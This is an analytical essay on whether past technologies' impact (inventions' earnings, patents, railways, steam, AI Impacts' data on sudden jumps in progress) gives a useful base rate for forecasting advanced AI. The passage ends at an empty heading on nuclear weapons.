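# Base rates from past technologies as evidence about the impact of advanced AI

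## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People who try to foresee the effects of advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do, have no earlier case of it to consult. Many of them consult the record of other technologies instead. Inventors have produced an enormous number of devices, processes and materials, and only a few of these changed how most people live. Some people infer from that record that advanced AI will probably change the world little too, or at any rate less than its proponents expect. Their inference uses a base rate, which is the share of cases in a class that had a given outcome: here, the share of technologies that had a very large impact. In steps, it runs:

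1. Most technologies have had a modest impact on the world.
2. Advanced AI is a technology.
3. So, before anyone considers the details of advanced AI, a very large impact from it is improbable.

Few people would deny that only a small number of technologies have had the largest impacts. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* ranks inventions by impact. Credit cards and social media are 7s, among the leading inventions of their decade. Automobiles, electricity and the internet rank higher, as candidates for the technology of the century. Fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press are 9s, a group small enough to count "on one or two hands". These ranks are judgements, not measurements, but moving the printing press down a level or social media up one would still leave a short list at the top and a very long one beneath it.

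The premises do not entail the conclusion. If most As are B, and this is an A, it is probable that this A is B, but only for someone who knows nothing else relevant about it. This is why the conclusion includes the words "before anyone considers the details", which people tend to drop. Almost everyone could accept the conclusion as a starting point, but without those words it becomes a forecast, which the premises do not support. An improbable outcome can still matter, since even a one per cent chance of something on the scale of agriculture would deserve a good deal of attention.

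### Three conclusions from one record

"Impact" means the difference a technology makes to the world. People measure that difference in several ways, so they draw at least three different conclusions from the same record of past technologies.

In the economic version of the argument, advanced AI will add modestly to output and growth, as most useful inventions do. In the discussion of *The Technology Bucket Error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer applies "all past information" to AI and concludes that it is "probably a useful tool". The newsletter essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* gives a historical version, in which scientific and industrial revolutions begin with a burst of innovation and end in stagnation, and all of them so far met diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence. The pattern of slowing is real evidence,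 but the absence of superintelligence is much weaker evidence because no earlier revolution was an attempt to build thinking machines. In 1900, it was equally true that no revolution in transport had ever produced powered flight.

Another conclusion is that even if AI ends up mattering a great deal, it will get there by steady improvement, with no sudden jump. Katja Grace, who then ran AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence about the long-term effects of AI, studied cotton gins and other old machines to check this. In the interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), she explained that if somebody claims AI will see a huge jump, she asks whether things in general see huge jumps, and then whether AI differs from them in some way that would make it "more jumpy". Filan, the interviewer, summed up her findings by saying that jumps do happen and that one should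 not expect one from "a random technology", but that a decent argument could make one credible in a particular case. Grace thought that was about right. She added that a jump at any particular level of progress, such as the level at which AI matches people, must be much less likely than a jump somewhere in a technology's history.

The remaining conclusion is that advanced AI will have little effect on humanity's long-run future. Its best-known form comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* summarises his view as a low prior probability that any given problem will reduce the future's expected value by 10 per cent.

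A person can accept any one of these conclusions and reject the others. A technology might transform the economy over eighty years without any abrupt advance, or it might advance abruptly on a measure that few people care about. Evidence for one conclusion therefore does not support the others without further argument.

### Robin Hanson in 2019

The economist Robin Hanson reasons at length from past technologies in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), a discussion with Asya Bergal and Robert Long from September of that year. He defends the conclusion about the path of progress, but firmly believes that AI will matter a great deal: "AI's going to be a big fraction of the world when it shows up." He doubts that it will show up soon, or without warning.

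Hanson's central idea is "lumpiness", the degree to which progress comes in a few large pieces rather than many small ones. If human-level AI will arrive in a single lump, at an unforeseeable moment and after an average wait of two centuries, the chance of arrival is about 1 in 200 every year, including the next one. Hanson grants that this is high enough to justify preparing now. If AI instead needs a great many small advances, the wait might be 10 per cent shorter or longer than two centuries, but arrival next year is almost impossible. His figures fit a standard result in probability. If a wait consists of *n* independent steps of the same average length, each as unpredictable as the single lump, its spread relative to its average is 1/√*n*, which is 100 per cent for one step and 10 per cent for a hundred. Two people who agree on the average date can therefore give very different probabilities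 for next year if they disagree about lumpiness.

To estimate how lumpy AI progress will be, meaning how much of it will come in a few large jumps, Hanson looks at how lumpy other things have been. Most academic papers get few citations, the most cited ones account for a fairly small part of the total, and the distribution looks much the same in every field. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. Each earlier boom in enthusiasm for AI rested on impressive demonstrations. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but considers it consistent with seventy years of computing. He concludes that human-level AI is probably at least a century away.

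The citation evidence seems to me the weakest part of Hanson's argument, since citations measure how much attention researchers pay to a paper rather than how much it improved a machine. Hanson partly concedes this when he says that fields may differ in lumpiness "in some more fundamental sense". The locomotive evidence is more relevant. His dates are from 2019, but his reasoning doesn't depend on them.

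Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the conversation in his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with almost all of it but still expected one kind of sudden jump. In his model, a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to absorb culture, let people learn most tasks. Once AI nears the human level in those abilities, the number of tasks at which it beats people will rise sharply, even if the abilities themselves improve smoothly. Shah does not much like this number as a measure of progress, but many people use it. Whether progress jumps suddenly may therefore depend on how one measures it.

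Near the end of the conversation, Hanson applies the same method to experts' claims. Some insiders say they see radical potential in their field that outsiders miss. Hanson asks how often insiders say this, and "how often are they right?"

### The argument from large impacts

Other people start from the view that AI will probably matter enormously, and infer that it deserves attention now. AI Impacts reconstructs this "argument from large impacts" as follows. Advanced AI is likely to have a large impact compared with other developments, so it is more likely than they are to change humanity's long-term course. Other things being equal, developments with larger effects are more worth influencing. Influencing AI also seems tractable, so it is especially likely to be worth the effort.

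The name comes from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who in 2019 distinguished a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, artificial general intelligence will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution. In the strong version, it will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and since their intelligence gave them control of the world, they should expect to lose that control unless someone finds a reliable way to keep it.

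The base-rate argument casts doubt on the premise that AI will have a large impact, so neither side can take its own starting point for granted when arguing against the other. Ngo's two versions support that premise in different ways. The weak version still relies on a comparison with the past, but it compares AI with the industrial revolution rather than with typical inventions. The strong version reasons from what intelligence does, so no list of earlier inventions is direct evidence for or against it. Hanson could accept that the impact will be large and dispute only the claim about tractability, because he thinks useful work on a system's failures nearly always needs a concrete design to examine.

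One objection that AI Impacts lists damages both arguments, because it is unclear whether a single development means AI as a whole or one tweak to one algorithm. The more that is grouped together, the bigger each development becomes. The claim that "most technologies have had a modest impact" has the same problem. Almost no technologies matter if every patent is counted separately, but a good many do if steam, electricity and computing are counted as one item each. Another objection is that it is unclear whether AI's impact should be measured against a world without any AI or a world that stays as it is forever. Neither world is at all likely, and any figure for AI's impact depends on which one is used.

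### The outside view and why people respect it

Hanson's method is an example of the outside view, which means estimating from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the case at hand. Ngo's strong version uses the inside view, which relies on those details and a model of how the thing works.

The outside view owes much of its standing to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a 1973 study, they told some people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read individual sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer. The odds should have differed between the groups by a factor of more than five, but the answers were nearly the same. Even when a sketch gave no clue to the person's profession, people put the chance at about 50 per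 cent, as if reading a description had made them ignore the proportions. Kahneman later described the same failing in himself. He belonged to a team writing a school curriculum that expected to finish in eighteen to thirty months but took eight years. After the team made its estimate, a colleague recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

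This should trouble anyone who has a vivid picture of what advanced AI will do. But Kahneman and Tversky told their subjects the proportions, and that the sketches came from the set at random. AI is not a random draw from a set of technologies, and nobody tells a forecaster the right reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. "Technology" is one candidate. A narrower one is general-purpose technologies, such as steam power or electricity, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Large impacts are far more common in that class. The choice of class can affect a forecast more than everything else combined. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) obtained starting values from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the probability that artificial general intelligence causes human extinction by 2070.

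### Combining a base rate with evidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between a base rate and what one learns afterwards. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and a base rate can supply them. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

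Suppose a smoke alarm goes off one evening in a house where a real fire breaks out on one evening in 10,000, so that the prior odds of a fire are 1 to 9,999. The alarm sounds in 95 per cent of fires, and also on 1 per cent of evenings without one, usually because of toast. The likelihood ratio is therefore 95, and the posterior odds are 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105. It is still almost certainly a false alarm. The householder then finds that the bedroom door is hot. If, among evenings when the alarm is sounding, a hot door is 200 times more probable with a fire than without, the odds become nearly 2 to 1 in favour of a fire. The base rate was accurate and the householder was right to start from it, but two observations were enough to make a fire more likely than not.

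For technologies, the calculation is easy to set up but hard to complete. Suppose, for illustration, that one technology in a thousand has had a very large impact. The prior odds are then 1 to 999, and a likelihood ratio of about a thousand would make them even. The evidence is that advanced AI can do most of the cognitive work that people do, and the likelihood ratio is how much more often technologies of very large impact have had that property than technologies of modest impact. No past technology had it, so there is no frequency to look up. Any estimate of the ratio must come from a model of what such a machine would do, which means relying on the inside view.

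The property might also screen off the base rate, meaning that once we know about the property, the fact that AI is a technology no longer changes the probability of the outcome. Grace reasons somewhat like this about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. She thinks it would be strange enough that she would not dismiss it just because other technologies lack big jumps. For the period before it, while AI's usefulness to AI research is still growing, she thinks the historical record remains a fair guide. Others might draw the line between these periods earlier, or not draw one at all.

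## How large the impact of past technologies has been

No complete record of technologies and their impacts exists. The claim that most technologies changed little rests on partial records, each with its own measure of impact: what inventions earned for their owners, how strongly later patents resemble them, what a country would have lost without them, or how much they added to yearly growth. The claim holds up well for earnings. It also holds up for yearly growth, but by that measure even the steam engine changed little, which is a reason to examine the measure as well as the technologies.

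### What inventions earn

Most inventions earn little and a few earn a great deal. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from private firms and universities. The top 10 per cent of each sample earned between 48 and 93 per cent of that sample's total returns.

A related paper by Scherer et al., which probably uses the same eight samples, measures returns as profits, royalties or market value, depending on the sample. Two of the samples cover new drugs on the American market, 98 from the 1970s and 66 from 1980 to 1984, and give the present value of each drug's profits. Drugs reach the market only after a long selection, so the results would be even more lopsided if the samples also included every compound that failed in the laboratory.

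These figures support the premise, but they measure what an invention's owner received, which may be only a small part of what the invention is worth to everyone else. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments should judge a research programme by its few big successes rather than its many failures. They also warned that even a very large portfolio of projects does not average out luck, because so much depends on whether it includes one of the biggest successes.

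### What a heavy tail implies

Returns like these have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large cases account for much of the total. The Pareto distribution is a simple example. Suppose that every technology has an impact of at least *m*, and that the chance of an impact greater than *x* is

P(impact > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^1.2

The exponent of 1.2 is illustrative, but it is a fair choice because it gives the top 10 per cent of technologies about 68 per cent of the total impact, well inside the range that Scherer and Harhoff found. The median is the impact that a technology has a one-half chance of exceeding, which is 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.8 times the minimum. The mean is 1.2/(1.2 − 1), or 6 times the minimum. The top fraction *p* of technologies has a share of *p*^(1 − 1/1.2), so the top 1 per cent has about 46 per cent of the total impact.

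In this imaginary world, some 88 per cent of technologies fall below the average. It is correct to say that most technologies matter little, and a prediction that one picked at random will matter little is nearly always correct too. Yet the average depends on a few cases. About one technology in 4,000 has more than a thousand times the minimum impact, and these technologies account for a quarter of the total. Someone who surveyed a thousand technologies would have a better than three-in-four chance of finding none of them, and would then typically estimate the average at about 4.5 times the minimum instead of 6. A long record of ordinary technologies can therefore be accurate but provide little evidence about the part of the distribution that matters most.

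The right base rate also depends on the question. A new technology probably won't have a large impact, but someone deciding how much impact to plan for needs the mean, which is more than three times the median.

Under this Pareto distribution, technologies above any given threshold have a median impact of 1.8 times that threshold and a mean impact of 6 times. Once people know that a technology has a hundred times the minimum impact, the many smaller technologies therefore have no bearing on how much larger its impact will become. Real technologies may not follow this pattern at the highest levels of impact. A log-normal distribution, whose tail thins out faster, could fit samples like these and still produce far fewer technologies with very large impacts.

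### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

It is hard to find out how much old inventions earned, so economists often count citations, the number of times later patents refer to an earlier one. The American patent office recorded citations consistently only from 1947, so the counts can understate the impact of earlier inventions. By March 2018, Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had ten citations, while a 2002 patent granted to a five-year-old for a "method of swinging on a swing" had eleven. Several of the swing patent's citations came from patents on proteins that bind to DNA, so a citation does not always show that one invention influenced another.

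Both examples come from Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, who worked from the wording of the patents instead. They took more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010 and scored the similarity between pairs of them, giving more weight to a term if few patents had used it before the earlier of the two. Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888 therefore gets full credit for "alternating current", a rare phrase then and a common one later. They defined a patent's importance as

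importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

A patent scores high on the main index if it resembles few patents from the previous five years and many from the next ten.

To check the score, Kelly and colleagues listed about 250 historically significant patents. A score unrelated to importance would give these an average rank of about 0.50, where 1 is the top. Their score gave 0.74, and citations gave 0.54. Most of that lead came from differences between years. After correcting for these, the researchers got 0.78 for their score and 0.75 for citations. The score placed pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth, so the rank of a single patent is unreliable. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) reports that recent language models match people's judgements of patent similarity much better than traditional word-weighting methods do, and this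 score uses one of those traditional methods.

Kelly and colleagues define breakthroughs as the top 10 per cent of patents by importance. They chose that cut-off themselves, so their work can't show what share of patents are breakthroughs. They found that breakthroughs per head of population came in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. A rise of one standard deviation in their breakthrough index was associated with productivity growth 0.5 to 2 per cent a year higher over the following decade.

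They also compared importance with an estimate of each patent's private value, based on how the stock market reacted when the patent was granted. Among patents of the same type from the same firm and year, those at the 90th percentile of importance had an estimated value less than 0.5% higher than those at the median. Technical influence and private profit are therefore almost unrelated, at least when measured in these ways, so a base rate for one is a poor substitute for a base rate for the other.

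### A list of the largest

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar trace the growth of Western living standards to technological revolutions over the last 10,000 years. They name about two dozen general-purpose technologies, starting with the domestication of plants and animals and including writing, bronze, printing, the three-masted sailing ship, steam, electricity and the computer.

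A later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, lists six characteristics of a general purpose technology. Such a technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. It makes many further inventions possible, and some of these change the economy, society or politics. It has no close substitutes, people use it across much of the economy, and it starts out crude. The economic historian Alexander Field had offered the felt-tip pen as an example of a general purpose technology with trivial effects. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has plenty of substitutes.

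Even so, economists disagree about which technologies pass the test. In a review of the book *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) wondered why the wheel qualifies when the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever do not, and why ships are on the list but screws are not. Some economists recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution, while others see a handful in every period.

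The bigger difficulty for a base rate is that a large effect on growth is not one of the six characteristics. Bekar and colleagues left it out deliberately, so that economists could investigate the effects of such technologies rather than assume them by definition. Lasers qualify because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them, but they caused no great upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy. The cotton gin doesn't qualify, because it had only one purpose, yet in Field's view it arguably had a large effect on productivity. The list also omits candidates that fell short. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the six characteristics, but nobody has yet made them efficient enough for general use. Without a count of such cases, nobody can work out how often a promising candidate becomes pervasive, let alone how often it transforms an economy.

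### What America would have lost without railways

Economists have studied the impact of railways more closely than that of almost any other technology. Historians used to infer that railways were important from how widespread they were. Robert Fogel, an American economic historian, objected in the 1960s that wide adoption doesn't show a large impact, because railways that were only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good would still have spread everywhere but would have been worth very little.

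Fogel's alternative was to estimate the "social saving", the extra amount that society would have to pay to do without an innovation everything that it did with it. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of this work, writes it as

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity after the innovation

The social saving from a technology is the difference between what people pay with it and what they would have paid for the alternative. If a million people buy something for $8 that would otherwise have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million. Fogel estimated that American railways in 1890 saved more than a third of national income if horse-drawn wagons were the only alternative. But the country also had rivers and canals, and when he included them he concluded that railways had saved at most 4.7 per cent of gross national product on freight, or about two years of growth at the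 pace of the British economy in the middle of the nineteenth century. Even that figure does not allow for adjustments such as the extra canals that might have been built without railways. In one version of his estimate, Fogel added 37 of these, some 5,000 miles long in total, after working out routes and gradients as a canal engineer would.

His critics argued for both higher and lower figures. Boyd and Walton pointed out that he had assumed people would buy just as much transport at the old, higher price. They found that a more realistic assumption cut the estimate for passengers by 45 per cent. The method exaggerates the gains most for inventions that cut costs most. Leunig calculates that if a price falls to a tenth of its old level, and a 1 per cent cut in price raises purchases by about 1 per cent, the true gain to consumers is 26 per cent of the social saving.

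Paul David argued that Fogel had left out a large benefit. Cheap transport lets factories serve bigger markets, and bigger factories may have lower costs. David suggested that the full benefit might be ten times the social saving, although he named no industry in which this had happened. Leunig gives a plausible example, Sears, whose 786-page mail-order catalogue of 1897 depended on fast, reliable delivery. Albert Fishlow used the same general method as Fogel and got about twice his figure. Since two careful researchers differed by a factor of two on the best-studied case, small differences between the estimates for different technologies mean very little.

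Estimates for other countries vary far more. They run from 0.5 per cent of national income for China in 1933, through 4.1 per cent for British freight in 1865, to between 20 and 40 per cent for Mexico and Brazil shortly before the First World War. Researchers used different assumptions, so the estimates are not strictly comparable. But part of the spread is probably real, because Mexico and Brazil had few canals to use instead. A technology's impact depends on the place that adopts it and on what that place had before, so even a perfect record of past impacts would not measure fixed properties of the technologies.

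Recent work has mostly raised Fogel's estimate. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped the cheapest freight route between every pair of American counties and estimated how access to markets affected the price of farmland. Removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the total value of farmland by 64 per cent, and additional canals would have offset only 13 per cent of the loss.

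Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) found in *Growth Off the Rails* that the average county's manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. They took this as a sign that businesses were using too little of all three, perhaps because they could not borrow or had little competition. When a railway gave such businesses more customers and they expanded, each extra dollar of spending produced more than a dollar of output. Fogel's method leaves out this gain because it treats the rest of the economy as already efficient.

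Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity, which they define as the value of output minus the cost of inputs, would have been 5.5 per cent lower in 1890 without railways. They add Fogel's estimate of a 2.7 per cent direct loss from more expensive transport, which brings the total to roughly triple his figure. If they also allow for a smaller population, because fewer immigrants would have come, the loss rises to 27 per cent. But that calculation holds workers' well-being constant, so much of the loss reflects a smaller country rather than poorer people. Whether 27 per cent is the right measure of impact depends on whether one cares about the size of the economy or the welfare of its people.

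They also estimate that the railways' owners captured only 7 per cent of society's return on the investment. If other major technologies are similar, data on what inventions earn will understate the largest impacts, possibly by a factor of ten or more. Nobody has shown that this holds generally, and some patents earn money mainly by keeping competitors out.

### Steam against computers

Social saving measures a technology's benefit in a particular year. Growth accounting instead divides an economy's yearly growth among its sources, multiplying each sector's share of output by the rate at which its costs fall. If a sector produces 2 per cent of a country's output and its costs fall by 10 per cent a year, the country can make the same goods each year with about 0.2 per cent fewer resources, and the sector adds about 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. A technology must therefore either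 occupy a large part of the economy or improve very fast to noticeably affect total growth. Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth often start with this calculation.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied the method to steam power in Britain. He counted two contributions. The first comes from falling costs, as above. From 1850 to 1870 railways produced 4 per cent of output and improved their productivity by 3.5 per cent a year, so they added 0.14 percentage points a year. The second comes from giving workers more equipment. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 per cent a year over the same period, and railway profits were 2.1 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two figures gives another 0.12 points. Crafts compared his results with estimates for information and communications technology in the United States, which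 the economists Oliner and Sichel had made by the same method.

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Information and communications technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
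| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity during the period usually called the industrial revolution. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam supplied only as much power as water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital. Early engines ran at low pressure and used a lot of coal. Engines before Watt's needed about 30 pounds of coal for each unit of work. His needed 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines in the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. Steam did not spread widely until much of this improvement had been made. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, and that electricity had its main effect in America about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

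Computers added more to growth from a smaller base because they improved much faster. In 1974–90 computer makers produced only 1.4 per cent of American business output, yet their rising productivity added 0.27 percentage points a year to growth. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that their productivity rose by about 19 per cent a year, more than five times the railways' fastest rate. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared steam, electricity and information technology by a single method. He concluded that information technology's contribution was already relatively large before 1995 and that people had expected too much of computers too soon.

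The comparison is rougher than the table suggests. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts thinks that this exaggerates the gap but does not explain all of it. The method also omits benefits that nobody pays for, such as the gains when cheaper power lets factories cluster together. But it overstates a technology's impact by crediting it with all the labour and capital it uses, even though these would otherwise have produced something else. Crafts says that he has not estimated how much slower growth would have been without steam.

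Even steam added only modestly to yearly growth, but small additions accumulate. The periods in the table add up to a rise in British output per worker of about 23 per cent from steam between 1760 and 1910, and a rise in American output per worker of roughly 30 per cent from information technology in less than thirty years. Whether steam seems a small or a large technology therefore depends on whether one quotes 0.38 points a year or the total. Neither figure covers the move from farms to factories or the growth of cities, which is much of what people have in mind when they say that steam changed the world.

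### What counts as one technology

Crafts treats stationary steam engines and railways as one technology. Counted separately, they added 0.12 and 0.26 percentage points a year in 1850–70, which makes steam's best period look less impressive. Leunig reports an estimate by G. N. von Tunzelmann that all the steam engines in Britain were worth about 0.2 per cent of national income in 1800, and that Watt's improvements accounted for about half of this. High-pressure boilers and better valves came later and could also be counted as separate technologies. Listing every improved engine separately would turn one of the most important technologies in history into hundreds of minor inventions.

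The telephone raises the same difficulty. Kelly and colleagues list thirteen patents associated with it, most of them in the top 1 per cent by importance. These could be counted as thirteen great inventions or as one. Bekar and colleagues prefer to count related inventions together as one technology. In their account, electricity is the growing body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current. It includes the dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter and the transformer, none of which was the critical invention. But a narrowly defined technology can still have a large impact. Leunig calculates that the production line for the Model T Ford, one firm's method of making one car, saved about 1 per cent of American national income in 1916, five times the share that von Tunzelmann estimated for all the steam engines in Britain in 1800.

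The base rate of transformation can vary greatly with the unit counted, even when the history and its total impact stay the same. Suppose that history contains ten families of technology, each made up of a thousand improvements, and that one family transformed the economy. The base rate is 1 in 10 if we count families. If we count improvements, it may be zero, because no single improvement transformed the economy, or 3 in 10,000 if historians decide that three of them were decisive.

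The number of cases therefore depends partly on convention, but a forecaster can at least use the same convention for the past and for the case at hand. Dividing the two dozen general-purpose technologies by the nine million American patents gives a base rate of about 1 in 375,000, but this figure is meaningless because it compares whole families of technologies with single improvements. For a single new AI algorithm, the record of individual patents is a sensible comparison, and it suggests that the effect will be small. Advanced AI would be the product of decades of work on chips, algorithms and data, so it is better compared with whole families, including those that failed. Nobody has counted the failed families, which are rarely named or studied by historians.

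## Sudden jumps in technology: building heights, nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Earnings, patents and growth rates measure what a technology was worth or what followed from it, so they are little help in judging whether AI will improve steadily or in sudden jumps. Better evidence comes from how machines and structures have improved on particular measures, such as speed, height or power, and how often they improved a great deal at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which reached roughly its present form in 2020, searched such measures for discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the previous rate.

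### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and ended up with about ninety technologies or trends that might have jumped. For each one, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they looked for historical figures on a measure that the technology ought to have improved. There were usually several possible measures. A cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds, could be judged by the pounds of cotton it cleans per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of workers it injures. The choice depended a good deal on which figures they could find. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

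For each new record, they worked out how fast progress had been before it. They assumed a trend was either a straight line or an exponential curve unless it was very clearly something else, and when in doubt they usually chose the exponential. They calculated the previous rate as the average between the first and last points of the period they thought relevant. After one jump they did not immediately expect the faster pace to last, but after two in a row they started a new trend.

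They could then convert a jump into years:

jump in years = (new record − last record) / previous yearly progress − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 units is 200 higher, which is 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation is the same but uses the logarithms of the records. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend in a day counts as a jump of zero years.

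The researchers called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large". They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break with an established trend. If the earlier records are few or erratic, a new one far from the best-guess line isn't very surprising, even if the formula converts the distance into centuries. The researchers had no rule for deciding which jumps were robust, and Grace (2020) says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the judgements were her own. She adds that she would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the largest robust cases.

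### Ten large jumps

The project's main page lists 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Grace's summary also gives 38, but the start of her account gives 37. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century of progress on at least one measure. Another five produced robust jumps of less than a century, and 48 produced jumps that were not robust. These 63 events account for 88 jumps, because one event can cause jumps on several measures. In the current version, the 88 jumps are in 20 trends. Older summaries of the project have different counts, such as 68 jumps in 17 trends.

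These are the ten:

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
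| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of people and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
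| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

A very large number of years in the last column may mean that the new thing was extraordinary, or only that progress before it was extremely slow. The number also depends on the curve fitted to that earlier progress. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, a jump of about 400 years if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, in this case in the late 1860s. On that curve, the same ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

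### Building heights

The oldest jump in the table is the Pyramid of Djoser, the first of the great Egyptian pyramids. It is measured against only two earlier records for the tallest structure, one of 5 metres from about 10,000 BC and one of 13 metres from about 4000 BC. Between those records, heights grew by about 0.016 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have taken about 9,860 years to get from 13 metres to the pyramid's 62.5 metres. It took only 1,350, so the pyramid was about 8,500 years early, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* rounds to 9,000. A straight line through the same two points would make it about 36,000 years early. AI Impacts accepts that its early records are probably incomplete, but doubts that a few missing mounds or temples would remove a jump of this size.

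Four more record-breaking pyramids followed within about a century. The first, at Meidum, was 92 metres tall and counts as another jump of about 1,000 years, although Grace does not consider this jump robust, because it is hard to say what people should have expected after a leap like Djoser's. The tallest reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and no structure exceeded the pyramid's height by more than 20 per cent until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

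Grace noticed that jumps often come with a change in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She takes this as a sign that further fast progress is more likely after a jump, but calls it a quick observation that needs checking. Pyramid heights fit this pattern for only a hundred years. From Djoser's pyramid to the tallest one, the record grew by about 0.9 per cent a year. Extrapolating that rate would have been badly wrong, predicting a kilometre-high structure within another 230 years.

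The pyramids are also a good example of a jump that had little of the kind of impact the base-rate argument is about. Organising so much labour may have mattered to the Egyptian state, but nobody farmed, travelled or traded differently because the king's tomb was five times as tall as any earlier building, and nobody would have if it had been ten times as tall.

How large a jump the Eiffel Tower was depends heavily on the exact measure. At 300 metres, it was a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years in the height of the tallest freestanding structure then standing. Both figures are correct, and they differ because Lincoln Cathedral's 160-metre spire collapsed in the sixteenth century. The record for the tallest structure ever built had barely risen since 1311, and the researchers used its average growth over nearly 12,000 years, which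 was 1.4 centimetres a year. At that rate, the tower's extra 131 metres would have taken more than nine millennia. The collapse had lowered the record for structures still standing, and by the 1870s builders were breaking it again every few years. It rose by 2.2 metres a year between 1874 and 1884. At that rate, 131 metres would have taken about 59 years, and subtracting the five years since 1884 gives 54.

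### Nuclear weapons

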